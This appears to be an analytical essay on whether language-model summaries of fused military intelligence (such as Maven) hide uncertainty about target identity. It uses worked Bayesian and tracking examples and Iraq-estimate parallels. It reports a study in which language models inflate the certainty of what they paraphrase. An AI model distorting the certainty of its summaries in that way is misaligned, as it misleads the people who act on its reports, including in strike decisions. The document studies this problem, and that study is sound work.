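# Do Language Model Summaries Hide Uncertainty in Fused Intelligence?

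## From sensors and phone records to a written summary

Sensor fusion means combining readings from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is there. Ships, aircraft and driverless cars depend on it to navigate. Armed forces and intelligence agencies fuse a wider mix of radar echoes, drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals, phone records and written reports. The result is a map or list of objects, each with a position and, if the evidence allows, a type or a name. Since about 2024, some of these organisations have also connected the fused picture to large language models, which are software trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text, like the model behind the chatbot ChatGPT. An analyst can type a question in ordinary English and get a paragraph back.

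A written summary may hide how uncertain the underlying estimates are. Fusion software can keep a number with each estimate to show how far off it may be. A sentence such as "the courier is in the white pickup" has no such number, and it reads the same even when the evidence is weak. How serious this problem is depends partly on what kind of uncertainty exists at each step before the summary.

### One truck, from pixels to a paragraph

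This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A drone circling above a rural road films a white pickup truck. An intelligence agency suspects that a courier for an armed group uses the road.

Engineers often label the steps below using the JDL model, which a working group of the US Joint Directors of Laboratories drew up in the 1980s. The model divides data fusion into numbered levels, which are kinds of work rather than steps in a fixed order, and a real system does several at once. Level 0, a later addition, covers raw signals, before the software has marked out any object. At this level, a computer-vision model scores patches of each video frame by how closely they resemble vehicles in its training images. Where a score passes a threshold, the software records a detection and draws a box on the screen. A low threshold catches more trucks but also flags more sheds and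 shadows, while a high one misses trucks under trees. Unless the designer displays the scores, a box at 0.55 looks the same as a box at 0.95, so the display can hide some uncertainty before anyone starts writing a summary.

Level 1, object assessment, covers where each object is, how it moves and what it is. The software first links detections. It predicts where the truck will be a second later, searches for a new detection near that spot and adds it to the track, a series of position estimates that the system takes to belong to one object. It then blends the prediction and the measurement, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose the prediction puts the truck 100 metres past a junction, with a typical error of 10 metres, and a radar reading puts it at 106 metres, with a typical error of 5. The usual rule weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error, so the reading counts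 four times as much as the prediction. The blended estimate is 104.8 metres, with a typical error of about 4.5 metres, which is smaller than that of either figure alone.

That gain is real only if the two errors are independent and the reading came from the same truck. If two white pickups pass under a bridge together and the software follows the wrong one on the far side, the position is still accurate to a few metres, but it is the position of a different vehicle.

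A careful system stores the truck's position as a probability distribution, meaning a set of possible values with a probability for each. Here the distribution is a bell-shaped curve centred on 104.8 metres. For the truck's class, it might be a short list of probabilities that add up to one, such as pickup 0.7, van 0.2 and car 0.1.

Identifying someone in a vehicle usually takes evidence from a source other than the camera. One common source is metadata, which records details of a communication but not its content. A typical entry shows that one phone called another at 14:02 for three minutes through a particular mast. Suppose the agency attributes a certain phone to the courier, and that phone connected to a mast near the road as the truck went by. Before the match, analysts thought that one in ten white pickups on this road carried the courier. A match like this would occur nine times in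 ten if the courier were aboard. It would still occur three times in ten if the courier were not, because the mast serves a wide area and the courier may live there.

Of 100 such trucks, 10 carry the courier, and 9 of those produce a match. The other 90 do not carry the courier, but 27 of them also produce a match. So 9 of the 36 matches come from trucks carrying the courier, and the probability that a truck with a match carries the courier is 25%. This is the posterior probability, which is the probability of a claim after taking the evidence into account. The phone record has raised the probability from 10% to 25%, but the courier is still probably not in the truck.

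All of this goes into the fused record, the entry a fusion system keeps on one object. The truck's record would give its position to within 4.5 metres, alongside an identification with 25% confidence.

Such numbers deserve trust if they are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. If a system labels 200 vehicles as pickups at 0.7, about 140 of them should be pickups. If only 100 are, the system should have said 0.5. Checking calibration requires many cases with known answers. An engineer can collect these for vehicle types by parking vehicles in a field and flying over them. Known answers are much scarcer for the names of people in a war zone, and nobody can tell from a single case whether a probability of 25% was right.

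Level 2, situation assessment, covers relations between objects. For example, the truck has stopped at a compound where there are already three other vehicles, and a phone inside has called a known commander. Level 3, impact assessment, estimates what may follow, such as a meeting or an attack. Both levels rest on ideas about how an opponent behaves, which are harder to quantify than a radar error. At Level 4, process refinement, the system or its operators redirect the sensors, perhaps sending the drone lower to look at the driver.

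An analyst or a language model then writes a report from the fused data. The original levels don't cover this step, though some later versions add a Level 5 for the human user. The report then passes to many people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the US targeting process, citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places nobody may strike. A "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises on consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, from which an operations staff writes orders for the units. Most of these people presumably work from someone else's description of the target and never see the video or the phone records.

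### Language models in the Maven Smart System

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for combining intelligence feeds and planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyze drone footage with AI. Google left the project in 2018 after staff protests, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compiles much of the public information about the system. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a figure CSIS takes from journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

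Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one "common operating picture" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each, and a person can confirm or reject the label. CSIS found that in the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects one of these detections and compares the available strike aircraft or other weapons by time, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects without leaving the program.

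None of that needs a language model. Defense One points out that the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess bomb damage are older than any large language model. Claude, the model Maven used until 2026, seems to have been an add-on to them.

Many people could use this add-on. A Pentagon official put the number of Maven users above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps added an AI reporting tool in June (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*) and had opened the system to all its commands by October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

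Serving officials have given little detail about what the language models do. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, has spoken of "advanced AI tools" that sift vast amounts of data in seconds, which could describe almost any part of the system. Sean Batir, a former official, was more specific. Until 2025 he was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps for US intelligence. He told Manson, in remarks cited by CSIS, that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and that they can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns across time. This work falls under JDL Levels 2 and 3, where numbers are hardest to obtain.

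CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that names the tools. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can access an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets staff build new functions on a language model without writing code. A library of policy on sharing intelligence with foreign partners also uses a language model.

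Palantir's demonstrations go further than its documentation. In a 2023 video, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives information and proposed courses of action, and moves parts of the plan forward in the same window. The scenario was imaginary, and the functions were still planned at the time. A March 2026 company blog post is closer to the case of the white pickup. In one example, detections from an outside AI system went into Maven, where an AI agent could answer questions about them in ordinary language. In another, an agent took detections from drone sensors and generated "insights" and recommendations for next steps. So the software can turn a detection into a written paragraph, though a vendor's demonstration is weak evidence of how soldiers use it.

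Press accounts differ on how directly the language model is involved in choosing targets. Klare writes that commanders could use Claude and Maven together to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One, again relying on Joshi, reports that Claude did not directly recommend targets but helped to synchronise the other modules and gave the operator a simpler way to use them. The two accounts are compatible if other software did the ranking and Claude put the result into words. A model that only relays other modules' findings still matters to the question of uncertainty, because it determines how those findings are worded.

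The larger gap in the public record is what the model receives. A detection might include its confidence score or only the label "truck". A fused record might list every candidate identity with its probability, or only the most likely one. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published the input format, any sample summaries, or a test of whether the summaries' wording fits the evidence.

### Claims about speed

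Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. In her book, an anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Both figures may come from the same source, and the Pentagon has not published a measurement that would confirm either.

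The 5,000 are probably candidate targets that the system has prepared for someone to consider. "Process" cannot mean "strike" here, because US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day, by the White House count that Klare cites.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, makes a different claim in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. This figure is for planning and comes from a company that sells the software. It does not separate the effect of language models from that of the rest of the software.

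Even if these numbers are only roughly right, they leave little time for checking. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting cell with about 20 people. If a cell of that size divided 5,000 candidates among its members and everyone worked for the full 24 hours, each candidate would get less than six minutes of one person's attention. Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little information about why the machine had flagged each target. One man's habit doesn't show how the rest of the army behaves, but a reader in his position has only the information on the screen.

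### Which models Maven uses now

Until 2026 the language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS notes that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to get its models onto them. The arrangement broke down over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use", but Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk. In an interview on 20 March for Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*, Marine colonel Arlon Smith confirmed that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

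In August, a judge ruled against the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). An appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Neither ruling put Claude back into Maven.

In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He added, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, faster than both. In October, Sankar listed xAI, OpenAI, Google and models with freely downloadable weights,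 such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and said that users who build applications choose among them. Stan's report makes clear that Sankar was speaking of the Pentagon as a whole. We therefore have direct testimony that Maven uses OpenAI's and xAI's models, while its use of the others is likely but less certain.

In 2025, someone studying how Maven's summaries handle uncertainty could reasonably have tested Claude as a substitute. By late 2026, two Maven users may get summaries of the same record from different companies' models, and no public document shows which model handles which task.

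### Summaries outside Maven

The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a general platform for office and staff work that is separate from Maven. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the platform began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in the summer of 2026, with access for three million military and civilian workers. One official told Vincent that staff had been ordered to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. If other offices have similar rules, a report may pass through a language model even if it never enters a targeting system.

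James O'Donnell reported in *MIT Technology Review* in April 2025 that officers of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, deployed in the Pacific in 2024, had used language models from the company Vannevar Labs to translate and summarise foreign news and to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports. They worked mostly from open sources rather than sensor data such as drone feeds.

In March 2025 Yuval Abraham reported, in a joint investigation by *+972 Magazine*, *Local Call* and the *Guardian*, that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence corps, had built a language model on a huge stock of intercepted Arabic calls and messages. Its developers wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people under surveillance. Abraham's sources said training was still going on in the second half of 2024, but they did not establish whether the unit had since used the model.

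## What it means for a summary to launder uncertainty

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot where the courier is, and it answers, "The courier is in the white pickup, 105 metres past the junction." The answer states the identification and the position in the same confident wording, but the fused record behind it has a precise position and only 25% confidence in the identification.

A summary launders uncertainty if it leaves the reader more confident in a claim than the source warrants and removes the signs that would let the reader notice. The warranted confidence is the probability a careful reader would assign to the claim after reading the whole source and taking its figures at face value, which is 25% here.

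Both halves of the definition matter. If the sentence had ended with "(phone match only, 25%)", a hurried reader might still have been too confident, but the summary would have included the warning. If the summary had left out a probability of 0.99 that the vehicle was a pickup, it would have removed a sign of doubt, but hardly anyone's belief would have changed. A sign of doubt can be a number, a hedge such as "possibly", a rival explanation, or a note that everything depends on one phone.

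### Faults that look similar

Every summary leaves things out, and most omissions, such as the serial number of the phone mast, do no harm. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) describes a way to choose what to keep. The analyst outlines the client's possible decisions, works out how each finding would affect the best choice, and reports the most useful findings first. By that standard, leaving out a doubt is ordinary shortening only if no decision depends on it. The 25% belongs near the top because a commander who knows it may well hold off.

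A summary can also launder uncertainty without inventing a fact. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A radiology report described extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation among others. Qwen3, a small language model, paraphrased the report and attributed the space to the disease. The patient may have had the disease, and the report mentioned both it and the space, so a checker who only confirmed that each item appeared in the source could have passed the paraphrase.

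The paraphrase lacked what Belem and colleagues call "epistemic faithfulness", which means preserving how certain a claim sounds as well as its content. Their measure, certainty distortion, compares only the two texts and counts both increases and decreases in certainty. Laundering is narrower because it covers only increases and depends on what the reader ends up believing.

Calibration is a separate matter because it compares many stated probabilities with the truth. Suppose a system records identifications at 0.6 when 80% of them prove correct. A summariser that changed 0.6 to 0.8 would improve the calibration, but it would still launder the record if readers couldn't see the change. A faithful summary can also mislead readers. If a record gives 0.9 for identifications that are correct only half the time, a faithful summary repeats the source's overconfidence, and a better summariser would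 not remove it.

### Earlier names for the problem

People were leaving doubt out of summaries long before language models existed. *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993), a classic of management theory first published in 1958, calls part of this process "uncertainty absorption". Someone in an organisation studies the evidence, draws a conclusion, and passes on only the conclusion. Colleagues who receive it can't easily check it, so they have to trust the person who drew it, and that person gains influence. March and Simon saw this as a normal part of organised work. A general who had to reread every phone record would have little time left to make decisions. Absorption becomes laundering when the conclusion looks more certain than the evidence justifies.

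That happened in the US intelligence agencies' October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Analysts had concluded that Iraq was again producing chemical agents and had stockpiled as much as 500 tonnes, much of it in the past year. The committee found that they based this largely on an earlier assessment that Iraq might have been transshipping chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That assessment relied largely on the presence of a particular tanker truck that analysts considered a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.

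The committee called this "layering", meaning that analysts build an assessment mainly on previous judgements without much new reporting. It accepted layering as legitimate and often useful, but criticized the analysts for not carrying the doubts of each layer into the next.

Suppose there was a 70% chance that the truck indicated weapons activity, a 70% chance that any such activity was transshipment, and a 70% chance that any transshipment meant renewed production. The chance that all three were true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If nothing else supported the conclusion that production had resumed, a reader should have thought it probably false, even though each step looked likely.

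The estimate instead stated flatly that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons". The committee concluded that the estimate had presented what analysts thought as what they knew. Even its admissions of ignorance could make the threat look larger. It said that analysts were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts because Baghdad hid so much, which suggested that the programmes were bigger than described. The gaps in the evidence were equally compatible with dormant programmes. A summary can therefore mention uncertainty and still mislead the reader.

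In remarks carried by PBS's *Intelligence Failures Background Report*, John McLaughlin, a senior CIA official, later acknowledged that the agencies had erred by publishing the estimate's key judgements, the short summary at the front, without enough caveats. He said the full text set out the doubts and dissents much more fully, but apparently not every reader had reviewed it. The Senate committee found that the full text had also failed to explain the uncertainties adequately.

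McLaughlin's version is a hard case for the definition because the doubts missing from the front pages were elsewhere in the same document. It is sensible to judge a summary by what readers actually see, and people who read only the front pages saw no sign of those doubts. Likewise, a chatbot's answer may link to the full record, but only readers who open the link will see the doubts recorded there.

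The phrase "uncertainty laundering" comes from statistics. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, complained that teachers and textbooks too often present statistics as a kind of magic that turns random data into firm conclusions. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Many journals treat a value below 0.05 as "statistically significant" and are reluctant to publish anything weaker.

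Gelman's objection applies not only to researchers who try many analyses and report the best one, but also to those who run a single analysis in good faith and would have excluded different data or compared different groups if the data had come out differently. An ordinary p-value doesn't account for those other possible choices, so researchers can regularly get "significant" results from pure noise, and a reader who sees only the word "significant" can't tell that this has happened. In these cases the p-value itself is misleading, whereas a language model can launder uncertainty even when the numbers in the original record are sound.

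Gelman put much of the blame on teaching, including his own textbooks, and on journals that demand clear conclusions. The same pressure could exist in a headquarters. A commander who wants to know where the courier is may prefer an analyst or software that gives a definite answer.

### A test from information theory

A theorem called the data processing inequality helps to make the definition testable. Let X be the claim that the courier is aboard, S the source record and T the summary. If the summariser learns about X only from S, the three form a chain, X → S → T, and

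I(X; T) ≤ I(X; S).

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rewriting the record can lose information about the courier but cannot add any. A well-calibrated reader should therefore be no more certain, on average, after reading the summary than after reading the source.

An example shows why "on average" matters. Suppose a model writes "The courier is in the vehicle" whether the report gives the identification a probability of 0.95, as 70% of the reports do, or 0.60, as the other 30% do. Both figures are well calibrated. Out of 1,000 such sentences, 700 come from the stronger reports, and 665 of those are true. The other 300 come from the weaker reports, and 180 of those are true. In total 845 are true, so a reader of the sentence should assign it a probability of 0.845.

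A reader who knows the mix and believes 0.845 is too sure when the report gave 0.60 and not sure enough when it gave 0.95. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The flat sentence leaves this reader with 0.62 bits, while someone who saw the reports would have 0.49 bits on average.

A reader who takes the sentence as fact is overconfident by 0.05 when the report gave 0.95 and by 0.40 when it gave 0.60. The weaker reports also account for 120 of the 155 false sentences.

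Most readers can't know the mix. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that decision-makers have to guess how strong the evidence is if experts don't tell them. A reader of the flat sentence could guess 0.845 only by luck or after long experience with the same model and the same kind of report.

A researcher could test this by taking many records with well-calibrated figures, showing people only the summaries, and asking them how likely each claim is. If their average answer is clearly higher than the average figure in the records, the extra confidence did not come from the evidence. The researcher would then have to check whether the summaries had also removed the signs of doubt.

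The theorem has two limits. A language model may use relevant information from its training or from another document, and then S has to include that material too. The theorem also compares ideal readers, who miss nothing. A tired analyst might overlook the best evidence in a 200-page file but find it in a good one-page summary, and would be right to become surer. So the benchmark has to be what the record supports, rather than how sure a hurried person feels after skimming it.

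### When the lost doubt changes a decision

If a reader acts whenever the courier is more likely than not to be in the vehicle, a threshold of 0.5, the missing figure makes no difference. The reader acts on all 1,000 reports and makes the same 155 mistakes, whether shown the probability (0.95 or 0.60) or only the flat sentence.

If acting on a false identification is nine times as bad as missing the courier, the threshold should rise to 0.9. Real decisions about strikes depend on much more than this ratio, including who else is nearby, but the ratio is enough to show the harm caused by the missing figure. In the table, each missed courier counts as one point and each mistaken action as nine.

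| What the reader goes by | Reports acted on | Mistaken actions | Couriers missed | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The report's figure, 0.95 or 0.60 | 700 | 35 | 180 | 495 |
| The flat sentence, believed at 0.845 | 0 | 0 | 845 | 845 |
| The flat sentence, taken as fact | 1,000 | 155 | 0 | 1,395 |

The trusting reader makes more than four times as many mistaken actions as the reader who sees the figures. The cautious reader makes no mistaken actions but misses every courier, including the 665 in the stronger reports. Dropping the figure therefore hurts even readers who don't fully believe the sentence.

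A summariser usually can't know how likely a claim must be before a reader should act on it. An operator deciding whether to send a drone lower for another look can reasonably act on a 25% chance, since a mistake wastes only some flying time. If someone copies the same sentence from the summary into a strike proposal, the reader of that proposal needs a much higher probability.

*Communicating Uncertainty* reports that some experts resist giving such figures because they feel an explicit statement of uncertainty conveys more precision than they have. That worry is fair for the courier's 25%, which depends on rough guesses about phones and masts. But replacing the number with "is" makes the false precision worse. An analyst who distrusts the exact number can instead write "possibly, but probably not", or give a range.

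### The argument in five premises

The case against language model summaries of fused intelligence has five premises. Together they imply that people who act on these summaries will sometimes be surer of a target's identity than the evidence allows, and will have no way to notice.

1. A fused record can be precise about place while identity remains doubtful. The white pickup's record is like this. A study of real records could refute the premise as a practical concern by showing that systems almost never hold a precise position for a target without an equally solid identification.

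2. The identity figure in the record may already be too high, for instance because the software counted one phone twice. A calibration check on the names of people identified in the field would refute this if the recorded probabilities held up.

3. Language models raise the expressed certainty of what they rewrite, or drop the words and numbers that carry its doubt. Belem and colleagues found that most of the models they tested raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but they worked with scientific and medical sentences. A test on fused records, using the models and instructions that analysts really use, would count against the premise if the summaries reliably kept the doubt.

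4. Readers take expressed certainty for strength of evidence. This would be false if people who saw only a confident summary gave about the same probabilities as people who saw the record. It would also fail for military readers in particular if their training had taught them to discount flat statements.

5. No later step restores the doubt. Anyone who handles the target between the summary and the strike could ask how sure the identification is. Evidence that reviewers routinely open the underlying record, and stop or delay strikes when the identification is weak, would refute this premise.

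The charge of laundering depends on premises 3, 4 and 5. If premise 3 were false, commanders could still be too sure because of what premise 2 describes, but the remedy would be better fusion software. Premise 1 explains why a reader might miss the problem, since an exact and correct location can make the name beside it look equally reliable.

Even if all five premises are true, they don't show that a language model does worse than the analyst it replaces. People wrote the Iraq estimate, and Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings written up by people were inflated as they passed through media outlets. To find out whether models add to the problem, someone would have to give analysts and models the same fused records and compare how much of the doubt remains in their summaries.

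## Knowing where a target is and knowing who it is

The first premise is that a fused record can give a target's location precisely while its identity remains in doubt. The white pickup's record fits this premise, but it is an invented example and not evidence about real systems. Tracking theory gives a better reason to take the premise seriously. Tracking software stores position and identity as different kinds of quantity, and most readings that make a position estimate more precise carry no information about the target's identity.

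### An ellipse for the place, a list for the name

A tracker stores a position as a best estimate and a covariance, a small table of numbers that describes the likely size of the error in each direction and how the errors are correlated. On a map, the covariance appears as an error ellipse around the estimate. Radar often measures distance more precisely than angle, so its ellipse can be long and thin. If the typical error is 2 metres both north-south and east-west, and the two errors are uncorrelated, the ellipse is a circle, and the target has a 95% chance of being within about 4.9 metres of the centre.

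Uncertainty about identity can't be expressed as a distance. *Mathematical Representation of Multitarget Systems* (2022) treats identity as a discrete variable with one value for each physical object, and distinguishes it from a label and from a class. The software assigns a label, such as "Track 17", for its own bookkeeping. A class, such as "pickup", usually narrows things down more than a label does but less than an identity. A tracker that handles identity properly therefore keeps a list of candidates with a probability for each. If the list gives the courier 0.6 and a shopkeeper 0.4, the two can't be averaged into a single estimate with an error ellipse around it.

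### Why more position readings don't help with the name

The Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking, does the kind of blending that put the truck 104.8 metres past the junction. For a parked truck and a single direction, each new reading leads to three short calculations:

K = P / (P + R)

new position = old position + K × (reading − old position)

new P = (1 − K) × P

P is the square of the estimate's typical error, and R is the square of the reading's typical error. With the truck's earlier figures, P is 100 and R is 25, so K is 0.8 and P falls to 20, which is a typical error of 4.5 metres, as before. A second reading of the same quality reduces the error to 3.3 metres, and a sixth reduces it to 2 metres. For a moving truck, the filter adds some error back before each reading, because the driver may have braked or turned, and the ellipse settles at a steady size.

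The formula for the new P doesn't include the target's identity, and it uses the reading's expected error but not its value. The same is true of the full version in *The Identity Management Kalman Filter (IMKF)*, by Schumitsch, Thrun and colleagues. So the ellipse would shrink just as fast if the software had locked on to the wrong white pickup.

Bayes' rule updates the odds that a name is right by multiplying them by a ratio, the probability of the reading if the name is right divided by its probability if the name is wrong. A radar echo from 105 metres past the junction is about as likely to come from the courier's truck as from anyone else's. The ratio is then 1, so the odds don't change, however many echoes arrive.

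This assumes that the readings carry no information about labels and that all targets move independently under the same rules, which *Bayesian sequential track formation* (García-Fernández, Morelande and Grajal, 2014) describes as usual in multi-target tracking. In one of the paper's examples, two targets are near positions 8 and 11 on a line, and the tracker locates each one to about half a unit. Target 1 has a 70% chance of being the one near 8 and a 30% chance of being the one near 11. A time step later, the odds are still 70 to 30.

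### The courier and the shopkeeper

A tracker has to match each new reading to a track before it can update anything. This task, called data association, is easy when the targets are far apart. Guibas explains in *The Identity Management Problem* that sensors may confuse vehicles that pass close to each other. After the vehicles separate, their positions can be clear again even if their identities are still uncertain.

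Suppose a drone is following two people on foot, and analysts know that track 1 is the courier and track 2 is a shopkeeper. The two meet in a covered market, where the drone can't see them, and leave by different doors. The software continues each track with the person who seems to fit it better, and there is a 20% chance that it swaps them. Later they meet again under some trees, and the chance of a swap is 30%.

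Track 1 still belongs to the courier if the software made no swaps, or if it made two and the second undid the first:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

Soon after they part, the drone again has each person's position to within two metres. The names look like this:

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Courier | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Shopkeeper | 0.38 | 0.62 |

This is an identity belief matrix, which Shin, Guibas and Zhao introduced in *A Distributed Algorithm for Managing Multi-Target Identities in Wireless Ad-hoc Sensor Networks*. Each row adds up to one because each person must be on some track, and each column does because each track must be somebody. After every meeting, the software multiplies the matrix by a "mixing matrix" of swap probabilities:

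new B = B × M

Here B starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first M has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it, and the second has 0.7 and 0.3. Shin and colleagues suggest estimating M from walking speed. The software calculates how fast each person must have walked to reach each exit, scores how plausible that speed is, and rescales the scores until each row and column adds up to one.

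They also prove that mixing never reduces the uncertainty about who is who. In the example, that uncertainty rises from zero to 0.72 bits after the market and to 0.96 bits after the trees, close to the one bit of a fair coin toss. A third meeting with a 30% chance of a swap would lower the 0.62 probability to 0.55.

The multiplication that gives 0.62 is valid only if swaps at different meetings are independent. If a swap in the market always led to another under the trees, the probability that the courier is still on track 1 would be 0.9. If a swap at one meeting ruled out a swap at the other, it would be 0.5. Swaps would not be independent if the software made the same mistake each time.

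García-Fernández and colleagues simulated a harder meeting, in which two targets followed exactly the same path for about 20 of 79 time steps. The sensor never missed a target or raised a false alarm. After the targets separated, the chance that the names were assigned to the right targets stayed at about 0.5, but the chance that each track kept following the same target from one step to the next returned to 1. An operator who saw an unbroken line on the screen after such a meeting could correctly conclude that it followed one person, but couldn't tell which one.

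### What tracking software does with a doubtful crossing

The software may not keep the 0.38. A simple tracker picks the more likely match and continues, and the display still shows "courier" next to track 1. *ARC-SORT* (2026), which presents a method for tracking targets in video, argues that crossings force an identity decision "at the moment of worst evidence". The method measures how much worse the match would score with the two identities exchanged. If the targets become entangled, it saves a description of how each looked beforehand, compares this with how they look afterwards, and can swap the names back once. This helps if the targets look different, but two white pickups filmed from high up may look alike.

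Identity switches are still common on public benchmarks of ordinary video. *PlugTrack* (2025) cut the number of switches on MOT20, a set of crowded street scenes, from 2,015 to 1,526 with one motion model, and from 3,531 to 3,153 on MOT17. These counts cover whole collections of video and give no error rate for a single crossing. *FC-Track* (2026) points out that they also don't show how long each error lasts. In its own test, half of the 308 switches lasted three frames or fewer, but about 30% lasted long enough to count as long-term errors. A brief switch matters little to someone reading a report an hour later, but a long one can put the wrong name in the report.

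A similar problem arises in drone footage of animals. *Movement based social interactions with label uncertainty* (2026) notes that a high frame rate often makes it possible to follow an individual reliably between frames, but that an animal's identity becomes uncertain when it leaves the picture and comes back. The paper's model therefore treats the match between sightings and individuals as unknown, even though each sighting has coordinates.

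Some older trackers turn doubt about identity into doubt about position. Suppose the two people are now 200 metres apart. If the software reports the courier's position as a single point, that point is the weighted average of the two tracks, 76 metres from track 1 and 124 metres from track 2. There may be nobody there, and the typical error is 97 metres. The two-metre precision applies to track 1, and would apply to the courier only if track 1 were certainly the courier.

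Schumitsch and colleagues found that trackers that blend the possible matches in this way quickly become unusable when identities are very uncertain. Their own filter keeps the ellipses small and stores the evidence about identity in a separate matrix. This is better engineering, but people looking at the map can no longer see doubt about identity as a large ellipse, and they can easily miss it if the matrix stays in the database.

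In *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, Farrell (2022) describes a track that evidence identifies as an adversary but that later becomes indistinguishable from a civilian's track. He recommends giving both tracks the same merged, ambiguous identification until new evidence arrives. He warns that if the user doesn't know the tracks were confused after the original evidence came in, the result could be "a catastrophically erroneous decision".

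Farrell also describes joining a new track to one that the sensors dropped earlier. The new track can then inherit the old one's point of origin, assessed intent and "pattern of life". This is useful if the match is right, but a wrong match attaches the courier's history to a stranger. A language model that summarises the stranger's record will then have plenty of detail about the courier to include.

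### What one clue about identity adds

Suppose the drone now films the person on track 1 walking with a limp. Analysts think this is three times as likely if the person is the courier as if the person is the shopkeeper. The odds on the courier were 0.62 to 0.38, or about 1.63 to 1. Multiplying by three gives 4.9 to 1, a probability of 0.83. A match with the courier's phone could be used to update the odds in the same way. A second clue pointing to the courier would raise the probability further, unless it was the same evidence in another form.

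The first clue would have raised the probability to 0.95 only if it had been almost 12 times as likely with the right name as with the wrong one. Such clues may be rare. Guibas notes that observations about identity can arrive much less often than observations of position, so a tracker may update the ellipse many times between useful looks at a face.

The limp is also evidence about track 2. If only two people are involved, the probability that track 2 is the shopkeeper rises to 0.83 as well, even if that person is now far away and has not been observed again. Schumitsch and colleagues give an example with four objects and three doubtful crossings, which leave eight possible arrangements. Identifying two of the objects at the end settles all four names. A system that kept a separate, unlinked list of names for each track would miss such inferences. A summary written from one object's record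 could miss them too, if the decisive evidence is in another object's record.

When a clue was collected also matters. Suppose analysts receive a clear photograph of the courier on track 1 after the second meeting, but it was taken before the first. It confirms what they already knew about the start of the track, so the figure stays at 0.62. Farrell's method applies late evidence to the track as it was when the sensor collected it, then works forward through every later confusion. A report that put "photo confirms courier" next to the current position would ignore those confusions.

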